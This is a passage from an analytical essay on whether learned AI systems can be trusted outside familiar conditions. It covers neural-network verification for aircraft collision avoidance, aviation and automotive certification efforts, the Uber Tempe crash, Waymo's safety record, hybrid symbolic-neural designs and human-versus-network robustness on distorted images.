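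Each network takes in the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice: carry on, turn weakly left or right, or turn strongly left or right. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove properties of these networks.

The networks have 300 internal units each, of a type called ReLU. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is either on or off. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the whole network is a linear function, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, can check it. For example, take a network with two units that computes

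$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

and suppose that an engineer wants to prove that $y$ never exceeds 2 when $x$ is between 0 and 2. If $x$ is at most 1, both units are on or at zero and $y = x + (1 - x) = 1$. If $x$ is more than 1, the second unit is off and $y = x$, which is at most 2. The first unit could only be off for a negative $x$, which is outside the range, so the proof is complete.

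A network with 300 units has $2^{300}$ combinations of "on" and "off", or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, so no computer could try them all. Reluplex extends the simplex method by letting a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, then repairing them during the search. It splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases only when a unit keeps needing repair. Often it needed to split on only about 10% of the units.

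For each property, the program looked for an input that would violate it. If the program could show that no such input existed, the property held.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| With an intruder directly ahead, the network never advises carrying on (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for carrying on never passes a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, out of time on 4 |
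| Under similar conditions, carrying on never gets the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| With an intruder close by and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | Proved for the one network tested |
| With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | Out of time on the one network tested |
| With a large vertical separation and previous advice to turn weakly left, the network repeats that advice or advises carrying on | False for the one network tested |

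The 35 failures in the third row turned out to be acceptable, because the networks favour repeating their previous advice. The failure in the last row was a real disagreement with the original table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the developers planned to retrain the network. An earlier certification method had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Those tests could reveal faults but could not prove that none remained between the cases tested.

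Katz and colleagues did not prove that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, which would also require a model of how both aircraft move after each piece of advice. They assumed the five input numbers were correct, so a faulty sensor could still lead to bad advice. Their program used ordinary computer arithmetic, whose rounding errors meant that even the proofs were not strictly guaranteed. It was also slow, taking about four and a half days to check the property in the second row.

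### The missing specification

ACAS Xu is close to an ideal case for verification. The networks imitate a table that already contains the right advice, and their five inputs have clear physical meanings, so an engineer can define "directly ahead" as a range of angles and distances. The critics' strongest answer to the engineers is that open-ended perception has no full specification to verify, because nobody can define "pedestrian" as a range of pixel brightnesses.

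*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the verification method to convolutional networks, which are often used for images, but it doesn't supply the missing specification. Certified defences against adversarial examples can work without one, but they don't show that the network's original answer was right.

Kang and Shaw concede much of this. They write that nobody would need the learned model if engineers could specify the desired behaviour precisely. They propose to judge software by its fitness for a purpose, requiring more or less evidence depending on the consequences of failure and the amount of human oversight. They think formal specifications and proofs are justified where failures are serious and oversight is low, but they would tolerate the error rates of generative AI where failures are minor and oversight is high.

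This advice is sensible, but it does not settle the hardest case, a driverless car that must recognise pedestrians. The consequences of a mistake are serious and oversight is low, so under Kang and Shaw's rule the car needs a proof, but its engineers can't write the specification that the proof would require.

The critics can make a similar objection to run-time monitors. A monitor must itself recognise unfamiliar conditions, and detectors built to do this often miss unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data. If the monitor in the braking example gets its distances from a network that interprets camera images, and that network fails to detect an overturned bus, the monitor will apply a correct braking formula to the wrong distance and let the vehicle drive on.

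But a monitor often has an easier task than the system it checks. It has to detect something solid in the road without identifying it as a bus, and a radar can measure distance without being trained to recognize buses. A person can also do the checking, as the radiologists did in the Swedish breast-screening trial. Conclusion (6) is therefore too broad. It is most convincing where there is no independent measurement to check the system, no safe state to fall back on, and no time for a person to intervene.

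### Certification in 2026

Aviation regulators usually expect developers to trace every function of a program to a written requirement and to show by testing that the function meets it, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains. A trained network has no lines of code that correspond to separate requirements, so regulators and manufacturers are working on other kinds of evidence.

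The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules on 10 November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or work with them. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and in September the agency had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA also issued a draft of wider technical guidance that covers reinforcement learning and systems that may work without a person present.

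In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur, EASA (2026) summarises the evidence developers should provide. They should state the boundaries of the operating domain and what the system should not be used for, and show that the system performs safely within that domain under normal, abnormal and extreme conditions. They should show how they collected, selected and labelled the training data, and that the data are representative. They should also show that the model generalises, and explain how they will detect changes in the data after the system enters service. EASA adds that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

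These are the right questions, given how the X-ray and sepsis models failed, but the answers are harder to judge. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, describe the operational design domain as central to EASA's approach. EASA doesn't specify which tools or processes developers should use to meet its objectives, so Werner and colleagues propose some. A developer can show that the data cover every condition on a list, but it is much harder to show that the list includes everything that affects the network's output.

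The main document for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, a less settled kind of document than a full standard. It supplements two older standards, one on faults in a car's electronics and one on hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a sensor works poorly in glare. Developers who follow it must derive data requirements from the car's safety requirements, analyse how gaps or errors in the data could cause harm, and check and maintain the data throughout the system's life. They must also relate the data to the inputs the system will receive in its intended conditions of use, and argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

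The most cautious of these documents is a joint standard for aircraft and air traffic control by the industry bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation of the seventh draft, the first version will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and do not change afterwards, so the network the regulator assesses is the one that flies. The draft treats a model and the data processing it needs to run as a single unit for safety purposes. Developers must set requirements for performance, data quality and the development process at the level of the whole system. The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The two bodies aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December.

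The draft also limits how much can depend on a learned model. Aviation grades functions from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Developers may use the new standard only for levels C to E, so it excludes functions whose failure could destroy an aircraft or cause serious or fatal injuries. The presentation describes this limit as a guard against uncertainties about a new technology. The industry's own draft does not yet offer a way to approve learned components for the functions whose failure would be most dangerous, which is close to what the critics claim in (6).

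## Driverless cars

Road transport has moved faster than aviation. Driverless cars already carry passengers in several American cities, so researchers can test conclusion (6) against injury counts.

Zhang Bo also uses driving as an example, arguing that no training can cover every situation a car will meet on the road. This is surely true, but people learning to drive don't practise every situation either. The important questions are how often situations missing from the training come up, how badly the car handles them, and whether anything else in the car or the company makes up for it.

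### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h). An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

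| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
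| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

The car was about 107 metres away when its radar first detected her. It could have stopped in about 28 metres at the hardest braking the system allowed, 7 metres per second squared, but it was still travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

The unstable classification is the part of the failure most likely to have come from a learned component. A person walking beside a bicycle combines two familiar things, and such combinations may have been rare in the training data, though the investigation did not establish this. What turned the changing labels into a collision was a set of rules that Uber's engineers had chosen:

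1. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions. It then had no record of her movement and usually assumed that she was standing still.
2. It predicted movement partly from the typical goal of each kind of object. A vehicle or bicycle would normally follow its lane, but a pedestrian away from a crossing had no goal. Even with the right label, the system could have predicted her path only by tracking her steadily as a pedestrian.
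3. When it recognised an emergency, it held back from braking for one second, because Uber was worried about false alarms. It did not alert the employee during that second.
4. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually.

The third and fourth rules mattered a great deal. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 22 metres away and travelling at 19.3 metres per second. If it had braked at the full 7 metres per second squared immediately, its speed at impact would have been

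$$\sqrt{19.3^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 22} \approx 8 \text{ metres per second},$$

or about 18 mph. This is optimistic, because brakes take time to build up force and Uber had also limited how quickly they could do so. But the limit was another design choice.

Uber knew that pedestrians sometimes crossed away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its operators reported meeting such pedestrians occasionally, and it trained operators for these encounters. The crash is therefore a poor example of a situation that nobody could have foreseen.

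Uber had also removed some safeguards. It switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In autumn 2017, Uber had reduced the staff in each car from two to one.

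The remaining employee was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, who tend to lose concentration when a car does most of the driving.

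Uber then changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changed, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and stop delaying emergency braking. It also turned Volvo's system back on and returned to two employees per car. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a later version of the software classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and braked in time. This suggests that the changes addressed this fault, but a simulation of a known crash is weak evidence of how the software would handle other situations.

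I think the Tempe crash counts against Uber's engineering and management more than against learning from data. As with the overturned bus, the car only needed to detect something solid in its way.

### How many miles without a death

One crash says little about how dangerous driverless cars are in general. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how much driving it would take to find out. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Call this rate $F = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ per mile. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would cover $n$ miles without a death with probability $(1-F)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse, the miles must be numerous enough to bring this probability down to 5%:

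$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3.00}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

The same rule required 3,000 trouble-free demands to show that a brake channel fails no more than once in 1,000. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. If the fleet were as deadly as human drivers, measuring its death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles and involve 96 deaths. The same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release.

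Driverless Future, a website on automated driving, argues that the calculation should count fatal crashes rather than deaths, because one crash can kill several people. In its figures for one year, 35,091 people died in 32,166 crashes. Counting crashes would raise the required distance by about 9%, to roughly 300 million miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes estimates based on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes.

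The calculation for a death-free record doesn't use the bell curve, and it extends easily to records that include deaths. If a fleet as deadly as people would expect $m = nF$ deaths, the probability of $k$ or fewer is

$$P = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \frac{e^{-m} m^i}{i!}.$$

Setting this to 5% gives about 275 million miles for no deaths, 435 million for one and 578 million for two.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs the best-documented driverless taxi service. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Waymo's safety data page. Waymo also uses the page to compare its cars' crashes, regardless of fault, with those expected of human drivers over the same distance.

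| Most serious result of the crash | Waymo cars | Human drivers (expected) | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% | 79–85% |

The classes overlap, since a crash with a serious injury also counts as a crash with any injury. The counts here are calculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions, and the intervals are calculated from those counts, with the human figure treated as exact.

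The human benchmark comes from police records in the areas where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human figure for injuries, because about 32% of crashes with injuries never reach police records. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries.

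Results for single cities are less certain. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

Waymo's advantage also varies with the kind of crash. Its cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the benchmark predicts 404, and in 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, where it predicts 72. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end injury crashes, with 88 compared to a predicted 169. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and the published totals do not show how often the Waymo was the car in front.

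Waymo has an obvious interest in these results. It calls its data "unequivocal" and says at least 841 people avoided injuries, but 841 is an estimated difference from a benchmark, not a count of people. Waymo's researchers chose the benchmark and made the comparison. However, Waymo must report crashes to the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculations. A peer-reviewed journal accepted an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, in which Waymo reported similar reductions, including 92% for crashes that injured pedestrians.

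A study by the reinsurance company Swiss Re, conducted with Waymo, provides a partial check. According to Waymo, its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, so the age of the cars alone can't explain the difference.

The results also cover a limited range of conditions. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The cities in the data get little or no snow, and the benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day. Waymo also combines the miles from every version of its software. This makes the totals more reliable, but a new version could be worse in some rare situation without changing the totals for months.

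The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. According to figures that Kalra and Paddock cite, alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and tiredness in 2.5%. This is the right benchmark for deciding whether Waymo makes a city's roads safer, but beating it doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for such drivers.

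### Whether the miles suffice for deaths

At the end of June, Waymo was less than 4 million miles short of Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million. Its cars were already driving more than 4 million miles a week when it published its results for 170 million miles, so they must have passed 275 million in early July. But that figure applies only to a record without a death. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. The Waymo was not to blame, but the death still counts because the human benchmark also includes the crashes of many drivers who were not to blame. With one death, the requirement is 435 million miles, which would take about nine more months at 4 million miles a week.

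Even this comparison is rough and may be unfair to Waymo. When two human-driven cars collide and someone dies, the national rate counts one death against the miles of both. If one of them is a Waymo, the death counts against Waymo's miles alone. Counting vehicles rather than crashes makes a large difference, since the national figures per million miles are 1.9 reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles. A fair test needs a benchmark for vehicles involved in fatal crashes on the same kinds of street. Waymo has published one, but it says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result, and it doesn't report deaths separately.

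In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list argues that Kalra and Paddock treat a car's mileage as the only evidence of its safety. A more realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had in the car.

The driving so far, with one death in 271 million miles, is good evidence against a disastrous system but weak evidence that this one saves lives. Suppose engineers were initially 90% sure that their cars had a fifth of the death rate of human drivers, and thought that otherwise the cars had twice the human rate. One death is about 20 times as likely at the lower rate, so their confidence should rise above 99%. But if the alternative is that the cars have the same death rate as human drivers, one death is only about twice as likely at the lower rate, and their confidence should rise to just 95%.

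Waymo's record on serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, since the crashes that cause serious injuries are usually of the same kinds as those that kill. The company also simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. It reports that its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are another reason to expect fewer deaths, but they come from the company's own simulator. They also cover only crashes that people caused, so they can't reveal a kind of fatal crash that only a driverless car would have.

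### School buses, dark traffic lights and poor visibility

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around such a bus while children were getting off. The school district in Austin then reported 19 similar cases since the start of the school year, some after Waymo had updated its software to deal with the problem. Waymo recalled the software on more than 3,000 cars in December. The district recorded more cases, and in January 2026 the NTSB began its own investigation.

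Stopped school buses are common, and the rule for them is simple. The repeated failures support premise (5), because Waymo knew about the fault and its first correction did not reliably remove it. These failures also don't appear in crash statistics, because a car that illegally passes a bus without hitting anyone adds safe miles to the record, even if a child could easily have stepped out in front of it.

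The power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 revealed a different weakness. A substation fire left about 130,000 customers without electricity and knocked out many traffic lights. Some of Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. It later said that its cars normally treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But some cars first asked remote staff to confirm it was safe to go, and the requests came in faster than the staff could answer. Waymo said it would give the cars information about regional power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

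The cars could mostly handle the situation here, but the fallback of requesting remote help failed. Suppose that each of 1,000 cars needs help 1% of the time. If their needs are independent, about ten cars will be waiting at any moment, and a small team can cope. If a power cut makes 300 cars request help at once, the same team is overloaded. This is the common-cause problem that affects redundant brakes and networks, and Waymo's average rate of requests would not have revealed it. Stopping at a junction is also not always safe, since the car may block a fire engine.

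The system Tesla sells as "Full Self-Driving" relies mainly on cameras and requires the driver to keep watching the road. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating it in about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. In March 2026, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall, because it was concerned that the system might fail to detect poor visibility or warn the driver about it.

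If the investigators confirm that concern, it will be a clear case of premise (4), with consequences like those in Tempe. A driver whose car has handled the road well for months is likely to pay less attention, and then gets no warning when the car can't cope with fog. Waymo's good record is not evidence that Tesla's system is safe, because the two systems differ in their sensors, their operating restrictions and the role of the person in the car.

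### Generating the rare cases

In June 2024, Zhang Yaqin, head of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, accepted that driverless cars lacked data on rare situations, which engineers call corner cases. He wrote that generative models, combined with real data, could produce good examples of these cases, fill gaps in simulations, and supply enough common-sense reasoning to handle sudden events. He predicted that by 2025 driverless cars would match experienced drivers in a large city with complex traffic, and that by 2030 a tenth of new cars would be able to drive themselves without supervision under set conditions. He also thought that fully driverless cars should be at least ten times as safe as human drivers.

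The prediction for 2025 looks fairly good. Waymo operates in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and by its own figures its cars have about a twentieth of the human rate of serious crashes and roughly a sixth of the human rate of crashes causing any injury. It is much less clear whether generative models are responsible for this. In February 2026, Waymo announced a generative model for simulation, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that can produce scenes such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. By then its cars had driven well over 100 million miles.

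The failures of the previous winter also suggest a limit to this approach. A generator can produce any number of intersections with dead traffic lights, but Waymo's cars could already cross most of those. It would not have revealed the shortage of remote staff unless someone had thought to simulate the whole fleet during a power cut. People still have to decide which situations to generate and what counts as handling them correctly.

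### Safer on average, with different mistakes

A driverless system can be safer than people on average and still fail in ways that people would not. It is never drunk and can watch in every direction at once, so it avoids many of the crashes that people cause. But one system lost track of which way a woman was walking each time it reclassified her as a cyclist or as something else, a mistake no attentive driver would make. Driverless cars can also fail together. People often pass stopped school buses too, but for various reasons, while a single fault can make a whole fleet do it. Cars across a city can also stop at junctions at the same time because they are all waiting for a response from the same office.

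Average safety matters most in judging conclusion (6). Errors in driving are grave, but judging by serious injuries, Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on the streets where they operate. The conclusion is therefore false as a general rule, although Zhang Bo is right that training can't cover everything. It is still a reasonable default for a system without such a record, or for the same system on roads and in weather that its record doesn't cover. Regulators also have reason to look beyond the average, because a fault shared by thousands of cars can cause many accidents before it shows up in the yearly totals.

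## Whether rules, hybrids or people do better in unfamiliar conditions

Conclusion (7), that a different kind of AI is needed, depends on whether the alternatives do better under the same unfamiliar conditions. The evidence so far is mixed. In Tempe, hand-written rules handled an unstable classification in a way that led to a fatal collision. Weather forecasts that combined physical equations with a statistical correction, however, performed well on record heat.

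### The designs Zhang proposes

Zhang and colleagues describe two designs and recommend pursuing both. One, the dual-space model, has a perceptual layer that turns pictures and sounds into vectors (lists of numbers), as current networks do. Its symbolic layer stores knowledge as words and relations and reasons with it. For this layer they take lessons from Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson drew on text equivalent to 200 million pages, narrowed the possible answers to about 100, then gathered and scored evidence for each.

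The hard part is connecting the layers. Zhang thinks the fragments that networks now learn don't correspond to parts such as a dog's leg, head or tail. A network that learned such parts could pass them to the symbolic layer, which would recognise a dog by how the parts fit together.

The single-space model keeps everything in the network. Words also become vectors, placed so that words with similar meanings are close together, and engineers bring in knowledge by changing the loss function. In one example from Zhang's group, the loss is roughly

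$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda\, L_I\big(\phi(x), s\big).$$

The first term penalises wrong labels. The second penalises internal features $\phi(x)$ that don't match $s$, a set of topics taken from text that accompanies the picture. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts.

Zhang and colleagues expect the dual-space model to be robust because it would work like a brain, but they admit that little is known about how brains work. They also don't know to what extent better algorithms can repair deep learning. In 2020, they wrote that systems answering multiple-choice questions about pictures and text did only slightly better than guessing.

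Models that handle pictures and text have become much better since then, mostly through more data and computing. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) reports that they describe scenes about as well as people, even for 100 pictures that had never been online. These models also turn words and pictures into vectors and process them in one network. They therefore resemble the single-space model, except that they get their knowledge from training data. This makes one of the two routes to third-generation AI hard to distinguish from second-generation AI.

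### A rule for stop signs

A stated rule can block some errors. In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes a network trained for driving that classified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, he writes, because they know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white.

Suppose an engineer gives the system this knowledge and a separate colour detector, which detects that the sign is red. The last column shows the network's probability for each sign multiplied by the chance that such a sign looks red, then rescaled so that the results add up to 100%. The figures are invented.

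| Sign | Network's probability | Chance of looking red | Probability with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 70% | 2% | 5% |
| Stop | 25% | 95% | 89% |
| Other | 5% | 30% | 6% |

The rule corrects the error without more pictures of taped signs. But it depends on the colour detector, and Brooks points out that the colour of a pixel has a very complex relationship to the actual colour of an object. A low sun can make a white sign look red. The rule is also vulnerable to distribution shift, because speed limit signs in much of Europe have a thick red rim. An engineer who took the car there would have to raise the 2% figure substantially.

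Adding a correct rule also doesn't prevent underspecification, because the learned part can still match inputs to the wrong symbols. Suppose a hybrid reads two handwritten digits and adds them by ordinary arithmetic, and every training example shows a 1 and a 3 with the label 4. If its network reads each 1 as a 3 and each 3 as a 1, the hybrid will get every training example right, but it will answer 6 when shown two 1s.

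### Expert systems outside their rules

Zhang and colleagues make a broader claim for explicit knowledge. In inductive logic programming, a program searches for a general rule that covers as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible and is consistent with background knowledge supplied in advance. This knowledge rules out most candidate rules, so a few examples can be enough. They conclude that this kind of learning is very robust and transfers easily to other fields.

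The claim about few examples is plausible, but they give no experimental evidence for the claims about robustness and transfer. They argue that transfer is easy because general knowledge plays a key role whenever a system moves to a new task. But their list of what can be carried over includes shared features and reusable parts of a model. Engineers carry over the same things when they start from a network trained on another task, as the makers of robot controllers do.

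Other passages in the same paper count against the claim. Zhang and colleagues write that symbolic methods are limited to deterministic problems in structured surroundings, and that knowledge-driven systems can only solve particular problems case by case. They also write that early expert systems were mostly too small to be practical, and compare building a usable store of common sense to the Manhattan Project.

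Rule-based programs can also fail on cases their rules don't cover. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, pointed out in the 1980s that MYCIN, a program for blood infections, would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else for a patient with cholera bacteria in the gut. The antibiotic would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of the disease long before the treatment ended. MYCIN had no training data, but it failed much as a neural network does on unfamiliar input, giving a confident answer with no warning that it might be wrong.

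Rules have an advantage when none of them applies, because the program can report that it has no answer, while an ordinary classifier always picks a label. But in the cholera case the rules did apply, and the people who wrote them had left something out. An engineer can also read a rule and change it, which helps with premise (5), as Uber's repairs after Tempe suggest. This helps only after someone has noticed the failure.

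### Learned guesses with an exact checker

The strongest case for hybrids comes from mathematics. In Lean, a language for formal proofs, a small program checks whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A learned model can propose proofs, and the checker rejects any that are wrong. The model's mistakes waste computing time but never produce a false theorem, provided the checker is sound.

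This makes even a very unreliable model useful. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 98\%.$$

Without a checker, there would be no easy way to tell the four or so correct proofs among the same 200 attempts from the roughly 196 wrong ones. An imperfect checker helps much less than a perfect one. If it accepts every correct proof but also 5% of the wrong ones, only $0.02/(0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.05) \approx 29\%$ of the accepted proofs are right.

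Google DeepMind's AlphaProof worked this way. In 2024, it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, after people had translated the problems into Lean. Lean's checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the translation matches the original problem. In 2025, experimental language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of that year's six problems, working in ordinary language. They found their proofs without a formal checker, but people had to read the proofs to see whether they were right.

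Exact checkers also exist for puzzle moves and for some properties of programs, but not for open-ended perception, which has no full specification to check against. Many of the critics' examples involve such perception.

Building exact rules into a system also doesn't stop its learned part from failing, as KataGo's defeats showed. The built-in rules of Go determined which moves were legal and who had won a finished game, but KataGo had to learn how to judge unfinished positions.

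A direct test of (7) would be to train a hybrid and an ordinary network on the same data, then try both in the same new conditions. Zhang and colleagues report no such test. They report that their group's method for cleaning up altered pictures won a 2017 competition for defences against adversarial examples. But the method was a neural network, so its success is little evidence of whether explicit knowledge helps.

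### Sutton's argument from computing power

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a reinforcement-learning researcher, argues that trying to build knowledge into AI systems is a mistake. Over 70 years, he says, researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a task into a program. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and a general method that uses far more computation eventually overtakes the program. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving as computing gets cheaper.

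Researchers explain Deep Blue's success at chess differently. Zhang and colleagues treat it as the great success of the first generation of AI, and credit it to knowledge from 700,000 games between masters, an efficient search method and a machine that examined 200 million moves a second. Sutton credits massive search, and recalls that researchers who had relied on human knowledge of chess were dismayed. Both accounts fit the facts. To decide between them, someone would have to run the program with less knowledge or with less search and see which change weakened its play more.

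Brooks replies that people still supply the knowledge, but in different ways. They design convolutional networks to recognize an object wherever it appears in the picture, and they put enormous work into training sets and labels. He also objects to how much power the systems use. The computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, he writes, compared with 20 for a human brain.

Brooks's point about people's work is right, but his example of convolution is weaker now. Vision transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks do. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) found that they handled distorted images better than standard convolutional networks trained on the same million images. Training on more data helped even more than changing the design. These results support Sutton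 on vision, where Brooks seemed to have the better case.

Sutton's argument is weaker as a reply to the critics than as a history of AI. Most of his evidence is about which methods perform best on a task, but a method can perform best on average and still fail badly in rare conditions, as Go programs such as KataGo have done.

### People and networks on distorted pictures

Critics often cite human performance as proof that something better than current networks is possible. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) compared people with three leading networks on pictures distorted in twelve ways, including noise, blur and rotation. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. They did about as well as the networks when only the colours changed, and better on every other distortion, often by a wide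 margin. With strong noise, one network classified almost every picture as "bottle".

The researchers then trained networks on distorted pictures. A network trained on one kind of noise beat people on that kind. But one trained on scattered black and white dots did no better than guessing on evenly spread noise, although the two look much alike to people. This is among the clearest evidence for premise (3).

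The 2021 study, three years later, compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, and the best models now matched or beat people on most of them. People still did better on five, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred pictures. The largest gains came from training on more images, up to 940 million. Adversarial training, which protects against deliberate attacks, made networks worse at handling random distortions, and turning a picture by 90 degrees halved their accuracy.

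Models trained on that many web pictures have probably seen noise and blur before. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six distortions that rarely occur on the web. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score about 6. EVA-G has the highest average of the networks, and ResNet-50 is an older design trained only on ImageNet.

| Distortion | Best person | Average person | EVA-G | ResNet-50 |
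|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of other pictures | 58.0 | 50.8 | 48.8 | 28.0 |
| Bent vertical lines | 55.3 | 43.6 | 53.6 | 18.8 |
| Digital glitches | 78.7 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 20.8 |
| Squares made lighter or darker | 63.4 | 53.1 | 97.2 | 23.4 |
| Shapes laid on top | 40.4 | 34.3 | 81.0 | 21.2 |
| Scraps of other pictures on top | 35.7 | 29.1 | 53.4 | 7.0 |
| Average | 55.2 | 47.0 | 67.5 | 19.9 |

EVA-G's lead over the best people comes entirely from the lower three distortions. At their strongest, the shapes and scraps cover more than 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models get the answer partly from the background. Such a shortcut would help here but cause errors in a test that put familiar objects in the wrong surroundings. Even so, a large network without a symbolic layer now recognises objects under these unfamiliar distortions better than people do, which is hard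 to reconcile with (7).

The comparison also depends on how long people see each object. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), people identified 69.8% of the objects when they saw each for 40 milliseconds, 88.4% at 150 milliseconds and 98.9% with unlimited time. So people also misidentify many objects in unusual poses when they see them only briefly. Most of the improvement came within 150 milliseconds, which is far too short to reason through a set of rules. Human robustness is therefore good evidence that better perception is possible, but weak evidence that it requires explicit knowledge.

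### The differences that remain

People and networks still get different pictures wrong. Researchers measure this with error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

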